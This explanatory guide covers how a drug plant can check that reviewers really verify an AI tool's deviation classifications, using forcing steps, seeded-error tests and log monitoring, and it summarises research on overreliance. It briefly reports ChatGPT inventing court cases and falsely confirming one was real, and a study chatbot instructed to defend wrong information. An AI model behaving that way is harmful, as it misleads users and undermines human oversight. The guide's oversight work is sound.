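Many form designers believe that people take more care over something they have to sign. The best-known research behind a version of this idea was about honesty. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before starting, rather than at the bottom. In one of their three experiments, car insurance customers who signed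 at the top reported driving more miles, which would normally cost them more.

In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six further studies, including a much larger repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, and found no benefit from signing first. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, examined the insurance data and found strong evidence of fabrication. The mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, a pattern that real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year.

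Even a sound result would have been of little use to a quality manager, because those experiments concerned people who knew the truth and had a reason to distort it. A reviewer who accepts "minor" because the extract from revision 6 supports it isn't hiding anything. Moving the signature might conceivably discourage someone from claiming a check they skipped, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who checked the wrong document. The failed replications also compared signature positions on a form, so they don't settle whether signing makes people more careful than not signing.

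Court filings are a harder test of signatures, because the signer already has a legal duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (unrelated to the FDA's Part 11), a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the decisions. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

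Courts in many countries have dealt with similar filings since. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions, some involving people without a lawyer. These cases show that a signature, a professional duty and the threat of punishment don't always lead someone to check, even when checking only takes a search for a case by name. They don't show how often lawyers fail, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer found an invented citation before signing, or the ones whose errors no judge noticed. The number of sanctions also grows as more lawyers use AI and more judges look for mistakes.

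Unlike a court filing, a closed deviation has no opponent with a reason to look up every citation, so sanctions or discipline for careless signing would reach only a small share of cases, and perhaps too late to change anyone's habits.

None of these studies tested a confirmation step in a working quality system. The coding study was controlled but used paid testers, most of the hospital figures come from routine records with no comparison group, and the signing experiments measured honesty. Bhandari's account concerns real quality reviewers but is one consultant's description of one client. This evidence therefore doesn't show that adding an attestation will help a plant's reviewers catch more errors.

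### Where these steps are still useful

The strongest reason to keep the signature is that it assigns responsibility. When one named person accepts a classification, colleagues know whom to ask about it, and that person has the authority to hold it back. If the company later learns that a reviewer was using a superseded procedure, it can also find every record that reviewer signed. Without signatures, it might have to reopen every deviation from that period.

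Dialog boxes can also catch slips, which are unintended actions such as clicking "close" on the wrong record. Someone who meant to click "hold" and is asked whether to close batch 2217 as minor may notice the mistake at once. The same box does little for someone who meant to click "close" because they had misjudged the case. The plant can therefore reserve dialogs for actions where a slip is plausible and hard to undo, and have each one show the batch, the class and the consequence. If a box appears for every proposal, it will probably stop catching even slips.

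Some slips can be reduced without a prompt. Prescribers occasionally enter an order for the wrong patient, with rates of up to 2 per 1,000 orders in emergency departments. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph at the top. The photograph required no extra time or clicks from clinicians. This was a cohort study, so the patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. The plant could put the isolator number, product and batch in large type at the top of each deviation, where a reviewer with two records open would see them.

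Prompts can also improve decisions if they are rare and concern real problems. Alongside the high override rates, the work on allergy alerts cites studies in which decision-support systems cut medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%. Those systems interrupt when an order looks wrong, whereas a routine attestation appears every time. For the isolator deviation, a prompt at signing that reads "The cited revision was superseded on 4 September" gives the reviewer a reason to stop. The plant can then drop the routine dialog and tick box and record the reviewer's responsibility in the signature's meaning instead, with wording such as "Classified by comparison with QP-114, revision 7".

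## Requiring reviewers to do something before they accept

A prompt such as "The cited revision was superseded on 4 September" appears only when the software detects a problem. For problems it can't detect, the plant can add a forcing step, a confirmation step that reviewers can't pass without working on the content. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

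### Six forcing steps and the ways round them

The software can show the reviewer the deviation report, the pressure trace and the procedure in force, and reveal the tool's classification of "minor" only after the reviewer has recorded their own. This could catch false statements and omissions, because the reviewer starts from the procedure instead of the tool's account of it, and so has a fair chance of finding clause 6.5 on open vials. It won't catch a wrong citation beside a correct class, because the two classes agree and nobody looks further. A hurried reviewer can enter "minor" at once and then adopt whatever the tool proposes. Judging first also takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

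Another option is to keep the accept button inactive until the reviewer has opened the cited passage. This could expose a citation to the wrong document or a statement that the passage contradicts. It helps with superseded revisions only if the software fetches the passage from the document control system. If it opens the tool's own copy, every reviewer will be shown the superseded revision 6. Reviewers can also get around the requirement by opening the passage and closing it without reading it.

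The software can also require the reviewer to re-enter a value from the source. For the isolator, it would ask for the duration of the pressure loss and the limit in clause 6.3, then compare the answers with the tool's. It would hide the tool's figures, because a hurried reviewer will copy any that are visible on the screen. If the tool counted four minutes and the reviewer enters six, at least one of them has made a mistake. This check is meant to catch false statements and does not detect omissions.

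Asking reviewers for a reason could catch a misapplied rule, because a reviewer who has to write why the deviation is minor may notice that the clause doesn't support that rating. It is also the easiest step to evade, since the reviewer can type "per QP-114" or paste in the tool's own rationale.

A question about the clause is harder to evade. If the software asks how long a pressure loss the clause allows for "minor", a reviewer who has read revision 6 will answer ten, and the software can block the acceptance. A question about whether vials stood open could catch the omission of clause 6.5, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. Reviewers will soon memorize the answer to the first question, which does no harm until revision 8 changes the limit and makes that answer wrong. The software has to check answers against the revision in force. If the AI tool writes the questions from its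 own files, they will contain the same mistake as its proposal.

Finally, the software can make the reviewer wait before the proposal appears. The wait gives the reviewer time to form an opinion but isn't aimed at any particular error, and a hurried reviewer will use it to answer email or open several proposals at once so that the waits overlap.

### The original experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing steps to decisions made with AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed results from 199 participants. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right three times out of four. When it was wrong, it missed the main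 source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient. Participants could catch the mistake by looking at the photograph, much as a reviewer can catch a wrong duration by looking at the pressure trace.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Others faced one of three forcing steps: clicking a button to see the suggestion, deciding alone and then updating their answer after seeing it, or waiting 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Another condition had no AI.

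| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

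When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately were 41 percentage points less accurate than people with no AI. The forcing steps recovered 19 of those points, which still left people much less accurate than those with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing steps made no difference to accuracy. Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have reduced accuracy when it was right, by about five points as calculated from the averages in the table.

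The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, which makes the simple 30-second wait attractive. However, participants had the photograph in front of them while they waited, so a wait at the plant would be useful only if the clause and the trace were already on the screen.

Participants rated the forcing steps as more complex than the immediate suggestions. They also trusted the AI less and liked the system less with the forcing steps, but neither difference was statistically significant. A clearer pattern was that participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. A plant that asked reviewers to vote on screen designs might therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

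Forcing steps may be least useful to the reviewers who most need them, those who enjoy mental effort less. Buçinca and colleagues also measured this trait, called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the ingredient more often with forcing steps, rising from 8% to 29% for people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for the rest. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, only people high in the trait improved significantly (from 2% to 11%).

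In their review, Blanchard and colleagues class the meal experiment as a study of skepticism and reliance but not of verification. The experiment showed that people followed the AI less and were right more often, which is the goal in a plant, but it didn't record what they looked at before answering.

### Less reliance on good advice as well as bad

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether such measures help people tell good advice from bad. Four hundred US adults answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars. Everyone first answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The logic advice was right about half the time.

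Four groups saw the advice in different forms. One saw it unchanged, another saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted in red and pink. The fourth saw reasons for an answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work out which answer the reasons supported. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

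| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio divides the share of right advice people took by the share of wrong advice they took. A ratio of 1 means people take advice regardless of whether it is right. All three changes reduced the wrong advice people took, but only the reminder improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). With highlighting and implied answers, people also took less of the right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. None of the changes improved the ratio in the bean task.

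The reminder's success is surprising, since general warnings did poorly in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it with longer use. That seems likely at 400 proposals a month.

The row for unchanged advice is probably more important for the plant. Everyone in this experiment judged before seeing the advice, so even the comparison group had gone through a forcing step. When the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, people still switched to it 56% of the time. The questions were hard, and only 36% of first answers were right. Judging first protects reviewers who know the procedure well enough to trust their own classification, but may do little for those who don't. People also could not tell when they had gone wrong, and on the logic questions their confidence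 rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

### Questions about an AI's plan

AI tools increasingly show a plan before producing a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on such plans with 214 people. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the error.

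One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs and gave the most accurate feedback. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing mental load. However, it did significantly better than only the what-if question, and no forcing step differed significantly from the plain "Proceed" button in overreliance or accuracy. Asking both questions was no better than asking one, though participants rated the combination most helpful.

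A second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order, which makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The comparison between tasks also reverses, with higher accuracy where the plans contained errors. The statistical model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback, in which case people who looked for assumptions did do better than the control group. The paper describes the two rankings as consistent and doesn't explain the reversal.

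The results were more encouraging in interviews with 12 other people, who often went back to the source material while answering, even if they had barely looked at it before. Asking a question can therefore prompt someone to consult the source, but a question about a clause, with a correct answer, would better test whether they read it.

None of the three forcing steps in the meal experiment required people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. None of these experiments tested requiring a written reason for accepting, so the only support for that step is that it seems plausible.

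### Checking extracted values against a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 US adults a task much closer to quality work. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. For example, participants read that a company's 2020 emissions in one category were 533 according to the AI, and were asked whether this was correct. The same screen showed the table and the rules for what counted as a valid value. The researchers had written the AI's answers and had the correct values from experts.

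The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions lasted. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

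When people had to type in the right value, they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics. A company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted wrong values.

Detection rates varied widely with what a reviewer had to do to spot the error. Participants caught 82% of values with a mistake such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply one of the rules on the screen. In one table the AI's value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. There were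 only ten tables, so some of these gaps may reflect one confusing table. Still, the pattern suggests planning for different detection rates across the plant's tools. Checking an extracted weight resembles the tasks with detection rates near 80%, while checking a deviation class against clause 6.3 resembles the one at 31%.

The bonus had no meaningful effect in the emissions task, where nine in ten people could expect nothing and participants found out about the bonus only afterwards. Payment did help in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, which paid for every correct answer and gave immediate feedback. The feedback may have helped more than the money.

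People who began with three wrong values were also no better at catching later errors than people who began with three correct ones. The task description includes no mention of feedback on those first answers, so people who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. The study didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain their results. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attitudes and choosing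 a varied group. Knowledge of the process still comes first for the plant, but if two qualified people share the work, it makes sense to give the more sceptical one the proposals where a missed error would do the most harm.

Participants spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds). Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors in the adjusted analysis, but they also rejected more correct values. The participants were paid online workers. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed. Ten tables may be too few for the extra typing to become tiresome, and Beck and colleagues think the effect could grow over a longer task.

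### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Extra work made people better at resisting a wrong answer in the meal experiment but worse at it in the emissions experiment, probably because of when they had to do it. The meal participants did the work before deciding, and mostly had to do it whether or not they then followed the AI. The emissions participants did it only if they rejected the AI's value, so accepting was quicker.

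The bean task fits the same explanation. When the advice left out the final calculation, people had to do it themselves to use the advice. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share for unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People seem to avoid whichever choice takes more work, with little regard to whether it is right.

These experiments suggest that rejecting a proposal should take the reviewer no more work than accepting it. This is an inference, because none of them varied the work of accepting and the work of rejecting within the same task, and none involved quality staff. Equal work isn't enough to make people check, since the questions about AI plans also came before the decision and had no clear advantage over a "Proceed" button.

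Making rejection easy may lead reviewers to reject proposals carelessly. In the emissions experiment, people rejected more correct values when they didn't have to supply the right one. If the plant's false rejection rate doubled from 5% to 10% of the 380 correct proposals, someone would have to classify another 19 deviations from scratch each month, which would take less than five hours at 15 minutes each. That extra work is reasonable if it keeps the plant from closing even one investigation because of a wrong "minor" classification. The plant can also satisfy the rule by adding work to acceptance, which makes rejection no more tempting than before.

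Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether each value is right and another correct those marked wrong. At the plant, the reviewer could mark a proposed class as unsupported, and a colleague in the quality unit would then write the justification and set the new class. Plants with one qualified reviewer on shift can't hand over the work this way, but they can at least ask for the same written reason whichever class the reviewer chooses. The separate field for the tool's proposal makes this possible.

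A screen can't fully equalise the effort each choice involves, since "major" may still bring more work after the decision. The plant can assign that work to someone other than the reviewer and avoid judging reviewers by how quickly they close deviations.

### Forcing steps at the example plant

The plant shouldn't require the same amount of work on every output, because reviewers would run out of time and find shortcuts. The table shows one possible allocation. The times are assumptions, but the first has a rough basis in the emissions experiment, where people took an average of 48 to 71 seconds to check one value against a table on the same screen. One minute per value is therefore a fair starting point.

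| Output | Forcing step | Assumed extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposed deviation class (400 a month) | Enter the duration from the trace and the limit from the clause in force | 2 minutes each, 800 a month |
| Deviations in sterile areas (80 of the 400) | Record a class before seeing the proposal | 5 minutes each, 400 a month |
| Batch-record fields that affect release | Enter the value again from the original entry | 1 minute a field |
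| Draft procedures | List what the procedure must contain before reading the draft | 20 minutes a draft |
| Summaries of planning meetings | None | None |

The two steps for deviations add 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to the 100 hours that reviewers already spend each month. A single reviewer doing all of this work would spend six hours a day checking instead of five. The increase may be smaller, since a careful reviewer already compares the duration with the limit and would only have to type them in.

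At a 30% detection rate, a full second review takes roughly 24 hours for each extra error it catches. The forcing steps would be as efficient if they caught one more error a month. Nobody has measured this in a quality system, but the meal experiment suggests a larger gain, because people followed a wrong suggestion 48% of the time with forcing steps and 64% without them.

The software should choose the 80 deviations that reviewers judge before seeing the tool's proposal, using information available before the tool runs, such as the room where the deviation happened. A wrong "minor" is the most serious mistake, but if reviewers judged first whenever the tool proposed "minor", they would soon work out that an empty class field means "minor", and the proposal would no longer be hidden.

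The reviewer opens the isolator deviation and sees the trace and clause 6.3 of revision 7, but not the tool's proposal. The reviewer enters the duration, six minutes, and the limit, five minutes, and records "major". The software then shows the tool's proposal of "minor", based on a limit of ten minutes. Keeping "major" and switching to "minor" each take one click. The tool's owner can see from the mismatch between the limits that the tool's files are out of date.

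A hurried reviewer might have recorded "minor" first, entered the same two figures and then seen that the tool had also classified the deviation as minor. The figures would still help, because the software can reject "minor" when the duration exceeds the limit. Applying clause 6.5 requires a third entry, on whether vials stood open, which would add another minute to the review of each sterile-area deviation, or 80 minutes a month.

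## Testing and monitoring whether reviewers check

The example plant's reviewer now types in the duration and the limit before signing, but nobody there knows how many of the month's 20 wrong proposals that reviewer catches. Medicines companies already measure how many defective vials their inspectors catch after filling. The plant can qualify its reviewers in a similar way, and draft Annex 22 would require some companies to monitor their reviewers' work like any other manual process.

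### How companies qualify vial inspectors

Companies must inspect every container of an injectable medicine for particles, cracks and other defects, an inspection covered by Annex 1 of the EU's GMP guide, on sterile products. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) describes good practice. A new inspector studies a training kit containing every kind of defect, then works beside an experienced colleague who inspects the same units again. The inspector then takes a test with a separate qualification kit, for which the company has set the pass marks beforehand. The inspector should find every critical defect and a set share of the major ones, and should wrongly reject no more than perhaps 5% to 10% of the sound units. Inspectors repeat the test at least every 12 months. After a second serious failure, they have their eyes tested and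 start again with the training kit.

The statistics go back to Knapp and Kushner's *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). The Knapp method treats detection as a probability, because an inspector may reject a vial one day and pass it the next. In an example from A3P (2023), an industry association, five inspectors each examined a test kit ten times, which gave 50 results for every unit. A unit they rejected 45 times would have a detection probability of 90%. Units at 70% or more form the reject zone, units below 30% form the acceptance zone, and the rest are in a grey zone. An inspection machine has to do at least as well as the inspectors on the reject zone.

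### What carries over to reading text

The plant can test reviewers in the same way, by showing them proposals with known errors and counting how many they catch. It also has to count false rejections. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* reports that these rise with the detection rate in vial inspection. The limits on working time are also worth adopting. Posset and colleagues recommend about 30 minutes of inspection followed by a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours a day. The plant's reviewer spends five or six hours a day checking proposals. Reading a procedure tires people differently from inspecting vials, but a plant that limits inspection time and not review time should have a reason.

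Other parts of the method don't transfer to reviewing proposals. An inspector looks at each vial for about ten seconds and finishes a kit of 290 in less than an hour, while reviewing 290 proposals at 15 minutes each takes more than 72 hours. Vials also look alike, so the same person can inspect a kit ten times without remembering which ones were cracked. A reviewer who has worked out that vials stood open during a pressure loss will recognise that case the next time, so the plant can't measure detection by repeating cases with the same reviewer and needs new cases or different people.

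A crack is also a defect regardless of the procedure, but a six-minute pressure loss that was correctly classified as "minor" under revision 6 was no longer minor under revision 7. Each revision of the classification procedure can therefore make some of the test answers wrong.

### Building the test set

The plant can have the tool produce proposals for closed deviations, then insert errors into some of them. It can introduce a false statement by changing the duration from six minutes to four while the pressure trace still shows six. A wrong source can be created by leaving the correct class and pointing its citation to a cleaning procedure. To create an omission, the plant can remove every mention of the open vials, so that a reviewer has to find clause 6.5 unaided. Reviewers should not receive deviations they handled before closure.

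Someone then has to confirm that each seeded error really is an error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) seeded errors in the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, and asked 12 experts to review them. They altered 34 scores but could use only 26, after excluding cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. They also set aside six unaltered scores that turned out to be far from correct. The plant will have the same problem with its unaltered proposals. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a set with 87 of them will contain about four natural errors, and a reviewer who catches one would be marked down for a false rejection. Two experts should classify every case independently, without seeing the proposal, before it enters the set.

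The difficulty of the seeded errors matters as much as their number. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on research papers with inserted errors that ranged from subtle to blatant, and almost every system caught more of the severe errors on average. A plant that seeded only glaring errors would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and each AI reviewer caught between 30 and 71 of them. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. People may do better on omissions than AI systems do, as the physicians in Biro's study did, but the plant can find out only if it scores the three kinds of error separately.

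Litvak doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the plant would have the same doubt about its own test errors. It could copy errors that reviewers have caught, just as vial kits take in new defects from production. But a set built only from caught errors would leave out the ones everyone misses, which the plant most needs to learn about, so it should also include errors found through complaints, audits or later investigations.

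Several of draft Annex 22's rules for data used to test models also make sense for testing people. The company should restrict access to the test data, log who opens it, and record when and how often it used each item. The draft also advises against generating test data with AI, although that would be the quickest way to write seeded errors. *Which Test Sets are used in the 100% Visual Inspection?* recommends that quality assurance approve each vial set, that staff check it every 6 to 12 months, and that every set have a logbook. A text set needs a check whenever one of its source documents changes.

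### Keeping it out of live records

Planting a wrong "minor" classification in the live system to test reviewers creates a false GMP record, and someone may act on it if the reviewer misses it. An industry team raised a similar concern about vial inspection in PDA Letter, warning that a paragraph in the revised Annex 1 on challenging inspection equipment could harm product quality because it could mean introducing known defects into a running batch.

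Airports test screeners during live work with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software tells a screener who spots the picture that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the method and that it helps airports identify screeners who miss too many threats, though the added images sometimes look unrealistic. A fake deviation would be harder to insert than a fake gun, because the pressure trace, the batch record and the shift note would all need fictitious entries in systems that hold real GMP data. The plant should use a separate copy of its quality software, with copies of the source records, and label everything in it as test material.

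Planted items might also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the rare targets in the real trials and raised hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment with two targets, T and O, found that the benefit depended on how often the extra trials contained the matching letter. If this carries over to text, planting wrong durations won't help reviewers notice missing clauses. Searching for letters differs greatly from reading a procedure, so the plant should run its test to measure whether reviewers check, and treat any extra alertness as a bonus.

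### Running and scoring the test

During a test, reviewers should work at their normal pace, with the screen, flags and forcing steps they normally use. *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* advises against giving vial inspectors unlimited time and recommends validating the inspection time during qualification. If reviewers normally have 15 minutes for a proposal, a test that gives them half an hour would measure a different process.

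Fatigue is harder to reproduce in a test. Posset and colleagues report that regulators sometimes expect companies to qualify vial inspectors under stress, including tiredness at the end of a shift. They doubt that this is possible, because people whose jobs may depend on the result are nervous, and adrenaline counters fatigue. Reviewers who know that the result counts therefore probably perform better in a test than in routine work. Spreading the test cases over several weeks, with four or five a day mixed into the normal work, would reduce this difference but not remove it.

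The share of errors in the set also affects the result. Posset and colleagues cite Knapp's finding that no more than 25% of the units in a kit should be defective, and say that companies usually use about 10%. People tend to catch more errors when errors are common, and both figures are above the plant's 5%, so the test score is best read as an upper limit on live performance.

For each case, the plant should score the reviewer's final decision, because a reviewer who doubts a wrong rating of "minor" but accepts it has still let the error through. Dong and colleagues recorded how far the experts agreed with each AI score and, separately, whether they then moved their own scores towards a planted one. On the first measure, given one planted error and one sound score, the experts would agree less with the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

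Suppose the set contains 116 proposals, 29 of them wrong. One reviewer catches 25 errors and wrongly rejects 6 of the 87 correct proposals, for a detection rate of 86% and a false rejection rate of 7%. Another catches all 29 but rejects 30 correct proposals, a false rejection rate of 34%. Those 30 proposals would have to be classified again from scratch, so the plant needs a limit on false rejections, perhaps 10%, the top of the range for vials.

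The plant can also score the software's flags and the reviewer together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure the share of deliberately seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. At the plant, this would be the share of seeded errors that get through despite the software's flags and the reviewer's check. The reviewer's own score still matters, because a flag that works well in the test may fail on a new kind of error.

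### How many seeded errors the plant needs

A reviewer who detects 90% of errors has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row, or about 4.7% for 29 errors. A reviewer with a lower detection rate would be even less likely to catch all 29, so catching them all shows a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

The plant can't get this evidence from daily work alone. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer would need to see about 580 live proposals to encounter 29 wrong ones on average, and about 770 to be 95% sure of encountering 29. Even 580 is almost a month and a half of the plant's entire volume. Someone would also have to classify every proposal again to find out which were wrong.

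However, a perfect score is a harsh pass mark. The table shows what reaching different pass marks proves and how often good reviewers would reach them.

| Pass mark, out of 29 seeded errors | Detection rate shown, with 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 caught | At least 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 27 or more caught | At least 79% | 43% | 82% |
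| 25 or more caught | At least 71% | 84% | 99% |

With a pass mark of 29, more than three quarters of the reviewers who catch 95% of errors would fail. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, notes the same drawback of simple pass-fail criteria in vial inspection, where detection is also probabilistic. A pass mark of 25 is more sensible because a reviewer who reaches it has shown a detection rate of at least 71%, well above the 30% that the plant assumed for planning. Even so, most reviewers might fail at first. If nearly all do, the plant should suspect the screen, the workload or the time allowed before it blames the staff.

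The 29 errors cover all three kinds. With about ten of each, a reviewer who catches all ten omissions has shown only that they detect at least about 74% of omissions. Showing at least 90% for each kind would take 87 seeded errors. At one error in four cases, each reviewer would need to check 348 cases, which would take 87 hours, or about seven hours a month for a year. A shorter test uses nine errors of each kind. Catching all nine shows a detection rate of at least 70% for that kind, and all 108 cases take 27 hours. The plant can also pool several reviewers' results to see which kind of error the group misses, which is more useful for redesigning the screen than for judging an individual reviewer.

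### Comparing two confirmation steps

The plant may want to know whether a new confirmation step works better than the old one. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors with a tick box and might catch 85% if they have to enter the duration and the limit. The usual formula for the number of errors each design needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is. With 0.70 and 0.85, n is about 118 for each design. At one error in four cases, that means 472 cases and 118 hours of reviewing per design.

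The formula assumes that results are independent, but one reviewer's results tend to be alike because a careful reviewer is careful in most cases. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If each reviewer sees 20 errors and ρ is assumed to be 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the plant needs about 342 errors and 18 reviewers per design.

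Few plants have that many. With four reviewers per design and the same ρ, the results never carry more information than 40 independent ones (4 ÷ 0.1), however many cases the reviewers check. It helps if every reviewer uses both designs on different cases, with half starting on each, because each reviewer's results can then be compared across the two designs. A software vendor or a group of plants could run a proper comparison more easily. If a single plant tries two designs on 15 errors each, and reviewers catch 11 with one and 13 with the other, it has learned almost nothing about which design is better.

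### Signals from daily work

Between tests, the plant can monitor reviewers using its logs of verification behaviour and how often they change or reject a proposal. These measures take little effort to collect but are easy to misread.

A normal rejection rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is catching errors. If a month's proposals contain 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 6 of them and wrongly rejects 19 correct proposals makes 25 rejections, a rate of about 6%. A reviewer who catches 18 errors and wrongly rejects 7 correct proposals has the same rate. A rate near zero, however, is a clear warning when the tool is known to be wrong 5% of the time.

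Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for more telling signs of overreliance. They asked 77 people, recruited at two universities, to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants had help from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible wrong information and defend it if challenged. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article task, for example, and 20 in the travel advice. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones, and compared the groups with how much wrong information each person had accepted.

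The study describes five patterns in how people used a chatbot. In the trip task, people who relied too much on the chatbot pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People who began by reading the task itself never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. In the article task, less reliant people made small edits in specific places, while heavily reliant people scrolled and then pasted a long passage at the end. In the ranking task, heavily reliant people went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Some also paused for a long time before questioning the chatbot, then adopted its answer anyway.

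The last two patterns are hard to interpret from logs. Someone switching quickly between two windows could be comparing a proposal with its source or copying from it, and a long pause could be doubt that the reviewer doesn't act on. The pattern most useful to the plant is reading the source first. Logs showing that a reviewer opened the pressure trace and the clause before the proposal are mildly encouraging, and the plant's software can record that order without tracking mouse movements.

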